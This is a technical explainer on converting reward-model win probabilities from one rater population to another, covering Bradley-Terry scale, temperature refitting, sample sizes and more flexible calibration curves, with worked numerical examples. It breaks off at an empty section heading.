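# Transporting reward-model win probabilities to a different rater population

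## What a reward model's win probability says, and about whom

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it on pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then use its rewards in place of human judgement to train a language model or choose among its answers, a practice known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The difference between two responses' rewards also implies a probability that a person would pick the first over the second.

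A reward model's win probability describes the source population, the people who made the comparisons. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to make these comparisons (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models. Most users of those models don't belong to such workforces. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model fits those raters.

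A developer may want to know how often another group, such as users in another country or nurses reading medical answers, would pick the first response. This group is the target population. The source population's win probability then needs converting, and the right conversion depends on how the two populations differ.

### From comparisons to a probability

Raters often compare two responses on a scale of five or eight steps, running from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. According to Lambert, developers usually reduce that answer to a binary signal before training. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank four to nine responses at a time and split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. Either way, the training data don't directly record how strongly anyone preferred the winner, so the size of a reward difference has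 to come from how often raters choose one kind of response over another.

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the link:

$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \sigma(k \times \text{gap}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The reward gap is the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, on the same prompt, so a negative gap favours the second response. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts this gap, multiplied by a scale factor $k$, into the win probability. The inverse of the scale factor, $T = 1/k$, is called the temperature. With $k = 1$, a gap of 0 gives a win probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. A smaller $k$ pulls all probabilities toward one half.

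Standard reward-model training fixes $k$ at 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the standard reward model as the case of a wider family in which the logistic distribution has scale 1. Elo ratings, which are used in chess and which *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits to model comparisons, use a different unit. The Elo formula divides rating differences by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

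Training looks for the rewards that minimise the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the rater actually made. Suppose raters pick the first response in a share $f$ of the comparisons of one pair. The loss on that pair is

$$-f \log \sigma(\text{gap}) - (1-f)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\text{gap})\bigr),$$

and its slope with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\text{gap}) - f$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so the best gap is the one for which $\sigma(\text{gap}) = f$. In other words, the gap is the log odds of the choice, $\log(f/(1-f))$. If 88 raters in 100 pick the first response, the gap comes out at log(88/12), very nearly 2. Ouyang and colleagues read their model's reward differences in just this way.

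Win probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues relied on this when they shifted their rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

In practice, a reward model has few labels for any single pair and has to generalise across pairs, so its score gaps can be too large or too small even for its own raters. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary user conversations, fits a slope and an intercept that map score gaps to probabilities on half of a benchmark, then checks the fit on the other half. The arithmetic below assumes a model that fits its source raters perfectly, so the change of population is the only source of error.

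### Scale and utility known only as a product

Economists who study how people choose between travel routes or consumer goods have used the same formula for decades. They assume that a person assigns a utility to each option, a number for how much the person values it, and that a random error is added before the choice. Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the scale factor $k$ falls as the variance of that error rises. Scale and utility enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every utility and halving $k$ leaves every probability unchanged, and estimation can return only the product. Fixing $k$ at 1 adds no information about either part, and Hess and Rose treat it as another way of acknowledging that only the product is known.

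The scale still exists even though it is not identifiable. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from EPFL's Transport and Mobility Laboratory, makes this distinction and describes the two extremes. As the scale approaches zero, people choose every option equally often regardless of utility, and as it grows without limit, they always choose the option with the highest utility.

*Robustly estimating the marginal likelihood for cognitive models via importance sampling* (2019) calls the scale "choice consistency". For raters, this is how reliably they make the same choice when shown the same pair again. A second team of raters might like exactly what the first team likes but concentrate harder, so that their scale is twice as large. On a pair where the first team chose the first response 88% of the time, the second team would choose it 98% of the time. A reward model trained on the second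 team's comparisons would have a gap of 4 on that pair, against 2 for the original model. Nothing in either model shows that the difference comes from concentration, so a reader who compared the gaps might well conclude that the second team thought the first response twice as good. The gaps depend on the source raters' consistency as well as their preferences, which is one reason why *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* cautions that ratings from separately fitted arenas cannot simply be subtracted from one another.

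Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison label depends on the difference in value between two responses multiplied by a factor for the evaluator's attention, and that labels alone are not enough to separate the two. A split near 50–50 can therefore mean either that the responses are about equally good or that one is much better in a way raters find hard to notice, for example because the other is fluent but contains a subtle factual error.

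A win probability pooled across raters also depends on how much they differ from one another. A win probability of 0.73 might come from a population in which every rater picks the first response 73% of the time, or from one in which 73 raters in 100 always pick it and 27 never do. If the same raters were asked twice, about 61% would repeat their answer in the first population, and all of them would in the second. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice, objects on these grounds to the common practice of fitting one representative person to choice shares pooled from many people. A small gap between two responses' rewards may therefore reflect inconsistent raters, disagreement among consistent ones, or two responses that really are close.

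This ambiguity does not affect predictions about the source population, because the formula uses only the product. It does matter when the raters change.

### Consistency and tastes

Tastes are the relative weights that raters put on the qualities of a response. If two populations share tastes but differ in consistency, every gap changes by the same factor. Fiebig and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, call this a pure scale effect, in which all the weights move up or down together and some people choose more randomly than others. If tastes differ, gaps change relative to one another, and some can change sign.

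Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, illustrates the distinction with travellers. Suppose income altered people's sensitivity to cost, travel time and changes of train all in the same proportion. Rich and poor travellers would still put the same price on a saved hour, because the common factor cancels when the weight on time is divided by the weight on cost. If income altered only their sensitivity to cost, they would price the hour differently. Because scale doesn't affect ratios of weights, comparing those ratios can show whether tastes differ.

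In this example, responses differ only in detail and warmth. Source raters give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.5, and the reward gap is the weighted sum of the differences between the two responses. In pair A, the first response is two units more detailed and equally warm, so the gap is 2 × 1 = 2. In pair B, the first response is one unit more detailed and one unit colder, so the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In pair C, the first response is two units warmer and equally detailed, so the gap is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

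Two target populations judge the same pairs. Target 1 weights detail and warmth half as much as the source raters do, at 0.5 and 0.25. Target 2 swaps the source raters' weights, giving 0.5 to detail and 1 to warmth. Each cell gives the population's gap, then the probability that one of its raters picks the first response.

| Pair | First minus second (detail, warmth) | Source | Target 1: same tastes, half the scale | Target 2: different tastes |
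|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 → 0.88 | 1 → 0.73 | 1 → 0.73 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.5 → 0.62 | 0.25 → 0.56 | −0.5 → 0.38 |
| C | (0, 2) | 1 → 0.73 | 0.5 → 0.62 | 2 → 0.88 |

For Target 1, once the factor of 0.5 is known, multiplying each source gap by it and applying the logistic function gives all three probabilities exactly. The probabilities fall by 15 percentage points on pair A, 11 on pair C and 6 on pair B, so subtracting the same number of points from each would get at least two pairs wrong. The correction therefore has to be applied to the gaps.

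No single factor converts the source gaps into Target 2's gaps, which are 0.5, −1 and 2 times the source gaps on pairs A, B and C. A factor of 0.5 gives the right probability on pair A, but it gives 0.56 on pair B, where the true value is 0.38, and 0.62 on pair C, where the true value is 0.88. No positive factor can turn pair B's gap of 0.5 into −0.5. Both targets choose the first response on pair A 73% of the time, so a developer who checked only that pair would mistake Target 2 for a group of inconsistent raters, when they care about warmth as firmly as the source raters care about detail.

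If the source raters and Target 1 have the same tastes, comparing their data shows that the ratio of their scales is 0.5, although neither population's absolute scale can be learned. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in a working paper on choice models, describe a standard model for such groups, with shared preference parameters and different error variances. Hess and Rose are sceptical of attempts to separate scale from tastes person by person without recorded characteristics, but they exempt models that tie scale to something measurable. Membership of the source or target population is measurable, so the exemption applies here. So does their warning that a scale difference estimated this way can absorb taste differences that the analyst left out.

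We cannot tell from the ratio whether Target 1's raters are careless or care half as much about everything. Both accounts predict the same choices, so the difference does not affect win rates. An analyst can measure consistency by asking raters the same question again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring each annotator on whether their answers stay the same over time, when the framing changes, and when the responses are reordered.

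#### How large such differences are in practice

The cleanest evidence on consistency comes from outside preference work. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people who had to say which of two rotated bars lay closer to a target angle. The task has a correct answer, so the judgements don't depend on taste. The slope linking the true difference to the log odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, a factor of six. Judging the angle of a bar is very different from judging an essay, and population averages should vary less than individuals do. Still, a factor of two between populations, as in Target 1, does not seem excessive.

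*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics with those of demographic groups, and found them poorly aligned with several groups. Prompting the models to take a group's point of view did not solve the problem. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, against 72.4% on labelers whose comparisons were in the training set. But all five groups came from one pool of contractors, so the experiment did not test transfer to a different population. Accuracy also depends only on the sign of the reward gap, so a model could keep its accuracy on a new population while all its win probabilities were far too high.

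The single factor for consistency is an approximation, because it assumes that raters are less reliable by the same proportion on every pair. Xing shows that when attention varies from pair to pair, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank a response below one that it beats. Suppose raters prefer response X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 88% of the time, because the flaw in Z is obvious next to Y. The fit ranks Y above X, even though X wins both its comparisons, because the lopsided result against Z raises Y's score.

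Real votes show traces of such patterns. Using 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous answers, Xing rejected the hypothesis that some set of scores produced the win rates (p = 0.008). The misfit was only about 0.003 bits per comparison, and either uneven attention or the mixing of different prompts and voters could have caused it. Because the misfit is so small, one number per population is still a sensible first model of consistency.

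### The target win rate

The quantity wanted is the share of target raters who would choose the first response, averaged over a fixed set of prompts and response pairs. For $N$ pairs,

$$W_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_{\text{target}}(\text{first}_i \text{ beats second}_i).$$

Keeping the prompts and responses fixed separates the effect of changing the raters from the effect of changing the material. In the example, the win rate is 0.74 for the source, 0.64 for Target 1 and 0.66 for Target 2. The two targets have similar averages even though they differ greatly on individual pairs, so a correction that gets the overall win rate right can still be wrong about most pairs.

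The definition follows *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which defines the preference for one response over another as the probability that "a randomly chosen human" prefers it. To compare two language models, the paper averages this probability over responses and prompts. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same formula but refers to a randomly chosen annotator instead. The win probability depends on which of these two pools of people is meant.

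If the target population contains groups with different tastes, its win rate is the average of the groups' probabilities, and a single set of rewards may not reproduce it. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three responses and three equally common types of person. Each type is certain about one pair and indifferent about the other two. Across the population, the second response beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each two thirds of the time. Every pair has a well-defined win rate, but no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A small change in the mix of raters can also change which response the fitted reward model ranks highest. It ranks the first response highest if the first type is slightly rarer, and the second if that type is slightly more common.

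### Which uses depend on the size of the gaps

Reported win rates depend on the rater population. If a developer uses a reward model to report that a new model beats the old one 74% of the time, that figure is right for the source raters but too high for both target populations.

Thresholds also depend on gap sizes. *WildReward* examines how accuracy rises when one keeps only the pairs whose score margin exceeds a cut-off. A cut-off of 1 corresponds to a win probability of 0.73 among source raters and 0.62 in Target 1, so the same rule admits much weaker preferences there than its designer intended. Another rule might replace an old answer only if at least 60% of people would prefer the new one. All three first responses in the example pass this rule among source raters, but the one in pair B fails in both targets.

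Some training objectives also use the distance between responses. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that a reward model should learn how far apart two responses are as well as which is better, and its training method enforces margins of varying size. Reinforcement learning also depends on this distance, though less visibly. Ouyang and colleagues trained their language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$. Halving every reward affects that trade-off in the same way as doubling $\beta$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error will therefore compensate for a common scale factor without noticing, but no choice of $\beta$ changes the relative weight of detail and warmth.

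Other uses depend only on how the responses rank. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several candidates and the system returns the one with the highest reward. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) does this with 64 candidates per instruction. Multiplying all the reward gaps by the same positive number doesn't change the winner, so neither does temperature scaling, which estimates that number from a sample of observed choices. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), which studies methods for combining many workers' labels, adopts temperature scaling partly because it adjusts confidence without changing any decision.

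A best-of-n system that serves Target 1 can therefore use the source reward model unchanged. For a system that serves Target 2, changing the temperature cannot fix the model. On pair B, that system returns the more detailed and colder response, although 62% of the people it serves would have preferred the other one.

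## Collecting a target sample and refitting one temperature

Temperature scaling needs choices from the target population, because source comparisons contain no information about how consistently other people choose. The developer collects a small set of comparisons from target raters, called the target sample, and uses it to estimate the scale factor $k$. The reward model stays frozen, so only the conversion from reward gap to probability changes.

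### Drawing raters and pairs

The developer first draws raters at random from the target population. If the target is nurses and only nurses from one teaching hospital reply, the fitted $k$ describes the nurses at that hospital. Each rater then receives random pairs from the prompts and responses whose win rate the developer wants to know. The developer shows the two responses in random order so that a rater's habit of picking the left-hand one doesn't favour either.

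The pairs should span small and large source gaps. Large gaps carry most of the information about $k$, but a sample made up only of large gaps cannot be used to check whether one $k$ fits throughout. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who treats some comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. One $k$ does not fit this kind of inattention at all gaps. Suppose the target raters share the source raters' tastes and scale but flip a coin on one comparison in ten. At a gap of 1, a win probability of 0.73 becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71, which corresponds to $k$ = 0.89. At a gap of 4, 0.98 becomes 0.93, which corresponds to $k$ = 0.66. Fitting $k$ only to large gaps would therefore give a value that is too low for ordinary pairs.

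The sample should also include small gaps, because a modest difference in tastes can reverse a preference when the gap is small. In general, the safest sample has the same mix of gaps as the material for which the developer will report a win rate.

Some pairs should appear twice for the same rater, well apart in the session. A preference has no correct answer to check against, so Liu and colleagues propose monitoring annotators by their agreement with themselves. For a rater who judges 20 different pairs, two or three repeats add little work. The repeats measure consistency directly, which will help later to interpret a low $k$. They should be left out of the fit, since a rater who remembers the first answer and gives it again adds no new evidence.

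Finally, the developer sets aside some raters, with all their comparisons, to check the result, because the win rate concerns people outside the sample. Splitting by comparison would put the same rater in both the fitting and test sets, and a correction that had fit that rater's habits would look more accurate than it is.

### Choosing the scale factor

Let $d_i$ be the source reward gap in comparison $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the target rater picked the first response and 0 otherwise. The predicted probability is $p_i = \sigma(k d_i)$. If the comparisons are independent, the likelihood of the observed choices is

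$$\mathcal{L}(k) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,y_i}(1-p_i)^{1-y_i}.$$

Maximising it is the same as minimising the log loss, $L(k) = -\frac{1}{n}\log\mathcal{L}(k)$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ and setting the result to zero gives the first-order condition

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,(y_i - p_i) = 0.$$

Each term multiplies a gap by the difference between the observed choice and the predicted probability. If target raters pick the higher-reward response less often than the source model predicts, the sum is negative at $k = 1$, so the fitted $k$ is below 1. Larger gaps get more weight, so the condition doesn't force the average predicted win rate to equal the observed one.

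The second derivative of $nL(k)$ is $\sum d_i^2 p_i(1-p_i)$, which is positive if any gap is nonzero. The loss is then strictly convex, so any local minimum is the global minimum. Newton's method finds it by repeatedly dividing the sum in the first-order condition by this second derivative and adding the result to $k$.

If we have a very large sample from Target 1, spread evenly over pairs A, B and C, we can replace the observed choices with the true probabilities of 0.73, 0.56 and 0.62. Starting from $k = 1$, successive steps give 0.35, 0.49 and 0.50. The last value is the factor already known to correct all three pairs exactly.

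A $k$ fitted to the target sample corrects for both the difference between the populations and any overconfidence the reward model has in predicting the source raters' choices. Predicting target win rates doesn't require separating the two. A developer who wants to know how much of the correction comes from the population difference can fit a second $k$ to fresh source comparisons and divide the target $k$ by it.

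Log loss is the usual criterion, but *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) instead matches a level of agreement. The study used triplets of objects from which many people had picked the odd one out. It estimated from their judgements a ceiling of 0.678 on how well any model could predict a single judgement, then chose the temperature that brought the model's average top-choice probability closest to that ceiling. This sets the model's confidence without testing whether it favours the same option as the people do. In a large sample, the two criteria give the same temperature if the model and the people have identical preferences, but they can give different temperatures if those preferences differ, as Target 2 will show.

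### How many comparisons one temperature needs

The second derivative also determines the precision of $k$. A comparison with gap $d$ contributes information $d^2p(1-p)$, and the standard error of $k$ is approximately

$$\text{SE}(k) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

At a gap of 1 with $k = 1$, the win probability is 0.731, and each comparison provides 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 units of information about $k$. A standard error of 0.1 requires total information of $1/0.1^2 = 100$, or about 510 independent comparisons. When $k$ is near 1, an error of 0.1 in $k$ changes any win probability by at most about 2.2 percentage points.

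The required number depends heavily on the gaps. The table assumes that $k = 1$ and that every pair in the sample has the same gap.

| Source gap | Win probability | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.420 | 240 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.439 | 230 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.283 | 350 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.089 | 1,130 |

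Pairs with nearly equal rewards provide almost no information about $k$, because the predicted split is near 50–50 whatever $k$ is. At very large gaps, almost everyone picks the same response, and exceptions are too rare to estimate $k$ precisely. The information peaks where $k$ times the gap is about 2.4. For Target 1, whose $k$ is 0.5, the peak is at a source gap of 4.8. Since the developer doesn't know $k$ beforehand, sampling a spread of gaps also protects against guessing the peak wrongly.

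Filling the sample with pairs that have reward gaps near 2.4 would halve the cost, but this is harmless only if the target population shares the source raters' tastes and errs by the same proportion everywhere. If either assumption fails, the fitted $k$ depends on which pairs are in the sample, and the estimate will be precise but for the wrong mix of pairs.

#### Many raters or many comparisons each

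The count of 510 assumes independent comparisons, but comparisons by the same person usually resemble one another. An unusually careful rater pushes $k$ upward with every answer. If each rater makes $m$ comparisons and the terms $d_i(y_i-p_i)$ have a correlation of $\rho$ within a rater, the variance of the estimate grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose $\rho = 0.05$ and each rater makes 20 comparisons. The factor is 1.95, so the developer needs about 990 comparisons from 50 raters. If each rater makes five comparisons, the developer needs 610 comparisons from 122 raters. If each makes 100, the developer needs about 3,030 comparisons from 30 raters. The developer always needs at least about 25 raters, however many comparisons each one makes, because beyond some point more answers from the same raters only improve the estimates for those raters.

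If recruiting a rater costs as much as $c$ comparisons, the cheapest design gives each rater about $\sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$ comparisons, which is 19 or 20 for $c = 20$ and $\rho = 0.05$. Specialists who are expensive to recruit should therefore make more comparisons each than crowd workers who are quick to recruit.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, which a pilot can replace with an estimate. Once the data are in, the developer can skip the formula and instead resample whole raters with replacement, refit $k$ each time, and use the standard deviation of the refitted values as the standard error. For Target 1, 50 raters with 20 comparisons each, spread evenly over pairs A, B and C, would give a standard error of about 0.07 at the same correlation. A 95% interval for $k$ would run from about 0.36 to 0.64, which corresponds to a win probability between 0.67 and 0.78 on pair A.

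Pairs create a similar problem because the reward model's gap on any one pair may be too large or too small, and showing that pair to 500 people does not average out the error. The 1,000 comparisons should therefore cover several hundred different pairs.

Practical advice often names much smaller samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's guide drafted with some help from language models, recommends refitting the temperature on 50 to 200 labelled examples from the new distribution and reports that this typically recovers 80–90% of the lost calibration. The guide concerns decision models in general, and its recommendation relies on another paper's finding that 50 examples are enough. At a gap of 1 and $k = 1$, 50 independent comparisons give a standard error of 0.32 and 200 give 0.16. Samples of this size would be enough to detect that a model's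 gaps are twice as large as they should be, but too small to guarantee a win probability within two percentage points.

Correcting with a small sample can still be better than not correcting. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) recalibrated language-model judges using 20 to 320 human-labelled examples. Averaged across judges, a simple logistic-regression refit beat the raw judgements on every metric in every dataset. But raw judge probabilities are easy to beat, and beating them does not guarantee that the remaining error is small.

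### What rescaling cannot change

The main limit of a single temperature follows from two properties of the formula. The logistic function always increases, and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. For any positive $k$, the product $kd$ has the same sign as $d$, so

$$\sigma(kd) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad d > 0.$$

Multiplying rewards by a positive $k$ never moves a win probability across one half. If two responses to a prompt have rewards $r_1 > r_2$, then $kr_1 > kr_2$, so the ranking of any list of responses to the prompt stays the same. A pair with a larger source gap also keeps a higher win probability than a pair with a smaller one.

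When the target population prefers the response that the source model ranks lower, rescaling can move the predicted probability toward 0.50 but not past it. On pair B, 38% of Target 2's raters pick the first response. The source gap is positive, so every rescaled probability stays above 0.50 and misses by at least 12 points.

The best $k$ for Target 2 has to satisfy the first-order condition across all three pairs. With equal numbers of comparisons on each, the condition is

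$$2\,[0.731 - \sigma(2k)] + 0.5\,[0.378 - \sigma(0.5k)] + [0.881 - \sigma(k)] = 0,$$

and its solution is $k \approx 0.66$.

| Pair | True probability in Target 2 | Source model, $k$ = 1 | Refitted, $k$ = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Refitting improves the estimated average win rate from 0.74 to 0.68, within two points of the true value. The estimates for the individual pairs are still off by 6, 20 and 22 points, and pair C is further off than before the correction. The three pairs need factors of 0.5, −1 and 2, so the single fitted temperature is a compromise whose errors happen to cancel in the average.

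Refitting one temperature lowers the log loss only from 0.627 to 0.611, whereas a model that knew Target 2's true probabilities would reach 0.537. The refit therefore removes less than a fifth of the avoidable loss.

The compromise also depends on the mix of pairs in the sample. The value of $k$ would have been near 0.5 if most of the comparisons had been on pair A, and above 1 if most had been on pair C.

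Fitting the temperature to how much the target raters agree, instead of to which responses they choose, would leave Target 2 uncorrected. Its raters split 73–27, 62–38 and 88–12 on the three pairs, and the source raters have the same three splits but on different pairs. The average majority is the same size, so the method returns $k = 1$. Minimizing log loss on the raters' choices at least pulls the probabilities toward one half when the reward model is often wrong.

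### More flexible curves

A developer who suspects that a single temperature is not enough can use the sample to fit a more flexible curve from reward gap to win probability. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) classifies methods for calibrating language-model judges partly by the kind of curve they allow and partly by how much paired data they use. The two are linked because a more flexible curve takes more comparisons to fit.

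The smallest step beyond one temperature is to add an intercept. Platt scaling does this by replacing $\sigma(kd)$ with $\sigma(ad+b)$ and fitting both $a$ and $b$ to the sample. However, swapping the two responses in a comparison changes the sign of $d$ but not of $b$, so their win probabilities no longer add up to one unless $b = 0$. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that report their own uncertainty, handles this symmetry by entering every comparison twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. When Platt scaling is fitted to data doubled in this way, the best intercept is always zero and the method reduces to one temperature.

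Isotonic regression assumes only that the win probability never falls as the gap rises, and it fits a step function instead of a logistic curve. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes an algorithm that pools neighbouring groups whenever their observed frequencies are in the wrong order, until each step equals the average frequency within it. This could correct for the coin-flipping that Liu and colleagues describe, where the curve flattens at large gaps in a way that no single $k$ reproduces.

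For Target 2, doubling the data gives six gaps, from −2 to 2, with observed frequencies of 0.27, 0.12, 0.62, 0.38, 0.88 and 0.73. The frequencies fall within each successive group of two when they should rise, so the algorithm pools each group, giving steps of 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81. Pairs A and C both receive 0.81, and pair B receives 0.50. These estimates are closer to the truth than the single temperature's for every pair except A, whose error grows from 6 points to 8. But no increasing curve can put pair B below one half or pair C above pair A.

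Without the doubling, isotonic regression gets the average exactly right but gives inconsistent probabilities when a pair is reversed. It gives pair B its true value of 0.38 and pairs A and C 0.81. The average is right because the fitted values always have the same mean as the labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) relies on this property when it fits isotonic regression from a judge's scores to outcomes on a small labelled set, but it calibrates scores, which have no reverse order. In a comparison, putting the warmer response in pair B first makes the gap −0.5. The fitted win probability can't rise as the gap falls, so it is at most 0.38 in this order too. Each response would then lose to the other at least 62% of the time, which is impossible because the two loss rates must add up to 100%.

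The doubled isotonic fit also shows that predictions can be perfectly calibrated yet wrong for every pair. Among the pairs to which it gives 0.81, target raters pick the first response 81% of the time on average, and the same holds at 0.50 and 0.19. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives a starker example, in which a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half the days. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

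Histogram binning sorts the comparisons into ranges of the gap and predicts the observed win frequency in each range. It assumes only that pairs within a bin are alike, and doesn't require the frequencies to rise from one bin to the next. With enough data, it could therefore predict a win probability below one half for pair B, if most pairs with a source gap near 0.5 were reversed in the same way. But in real data, the first response would be warmer in some pairs with that gap and colder in others, and a bin would average the two.

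Flexibility of this kind takes a lot of data. A bin needs about 490 comparisons to bring the standard error of a frequency near 0.73 down to two percentage points, which is nearly as many as the whole temperature fit needs. Ten bins would need close to 5,000, or somewhat fewer if many of the frequencies are near one. Isotonic regression sets the bins from the data and uses comparisons more efficiently, but its error at a given gap shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a temperature.

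Evidence from language-model judges also favours calibrators with few parameters. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several calibrators on scores that combined the verdicts of many judges, and found two-parameter Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, and its log loss of 0.001 on all four datasets was a sign of memorisation. Reward gaps vary more finely than these combined scores, so overfitting is probably less of a risk for reward models, but it could still easily happen with a sample of a few hundred comparisons.

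#### One temperature per prompt type

Another option is to keep the logistic curve but fit a separate $k$ for each type of prompt. Target raters might choose almost as consistently as source raters on recipes but far less consistently on tax questions. Roitman warns that the relation between reward and probability can differ between domains such as coding and creative writing, and that one global fit cannot capture this. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses a closely related model that learns a separate temperature for each group of annotators who share certain values. When an annotation belongs to several groups, the model averages their temperatures.

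Separate temperatures assume that consistency is uniform within a type, and each one needs its own data. At a gap of 1 and $k = 1$, ten types would require about 5,100 independent comparisons in total for a standard error of 0.1 in each type's $k$. With only 50 comparisons per type, the standard error is 0.32, and much of the apparent variation between types would be noise. It is then safer to pull each type's estimate toward the overall $k$, more strongly for types with fewer comparisons, than to use it unadjusted.

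This method also leaves the order of responses to one prompt unchanged, because they all share a temperature. It can change the order of pairs of different types. If pair A came from a tax question and pair C from a request for comfort, separate temperatures of 0.5 and 2 would correct both. This would work only as long as responses to tax questions always differed in detail and responses to requests for comfort always differed in warmth.

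### How reward-model studies fit and test temperatures

Until recently, researchers judged reward models almost entirely by accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) noted that very few works had examined their calibration, and that the order of responses in a dataset can distort the measurement. Preference datasets usually list the winning response first. If an evaluator compares the model's probability for that response with the outcome, the outcome is always a win, so a model that correctly gives 0.73 looks 27 points underconfident. Randomising the order or entering each comparison in both orders avoids this problem. Log loss is unaffected by the order, because reversing a comparison changes the sign of the reward gap along with the label.

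Calibration has since become a standard measurement. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated all the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a test set in which a model must pick the correct response out of four. *RewardUQ* compared reward models on both accuracy and calibration and found that a model's size and starting point mattered most. Neither paper's probabilities refer to a particular group of people, and a benchmark with correct answers is of little use for measuring tastes.

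Temperature scaling is also a common baseline for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) considers it alongside isotonic regression and histogram binning, and chooses $T$ using a measure such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. The probability being calibrated in that paper is the chance that a solution will succeed, so the developer can generate as many labels as computing time allows. A developer who needs labels from nurses can't generate them this way, which strengthens the case for a method with one parameter.

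Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these fits to pairwise preferences in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*. They trained 60 reward models for their main comparison, chose the temperature for each that minimised log loss on 11,026 calibration pairs, and then evaluated each model on 11,535 pairs with entirely different prompts. The ordinary Bradley-Terry models reached an accuracy of 73.6% and a log loss of 0.514, compared with 0.693 for always guessing 50–50. Across all training methods, log loss ranged from 0.511 to 0.534. With gaps averaging about 1.5, a calibration sample of that size would determine a $k$ near 1 to within about 0.02, so sampling error in the temperature is negligible.

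In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues tested whether a scale factor carries over to new prompts. They rescaled one set of reward models so that its average absolute gap matched that of another set on the calibration prompts. This rescaling requires no labels. On the evaluation prompts, the two averages still agreed to within about 0.4% of the original models' average gap. A scale factor fitted on some prompts therefore works well on others from the same source of data.

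Neither experiment changed the raters. Lin and colleagues used different prompts for calibration and evaluation, but drew both sets from the same datasets that supplied the training pairs. About nine in ten pairs in the original evaluation pool were from two versions of UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI model. The results support temperature scaling as a correction for a model's overconfidence about the raters it was trained on, but they don't show how well it works for other raters.

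A single temperature can also achieve little on human data when the population stays the same. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* fitted one to the vote shares of crowd workers on 39 datasets. The calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and observed accuracy, fell only from 11.98 to 10.64 percentage points. Averaging the vote shares with the output of another method before fitting the temperature reduced it to 8.48. The remaining error was in the pattern of the probabilities rather than their overall spread, so more labels would not have helped a single temperature remove it.

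## Testing whether the populations differ in tastes or only in consistency

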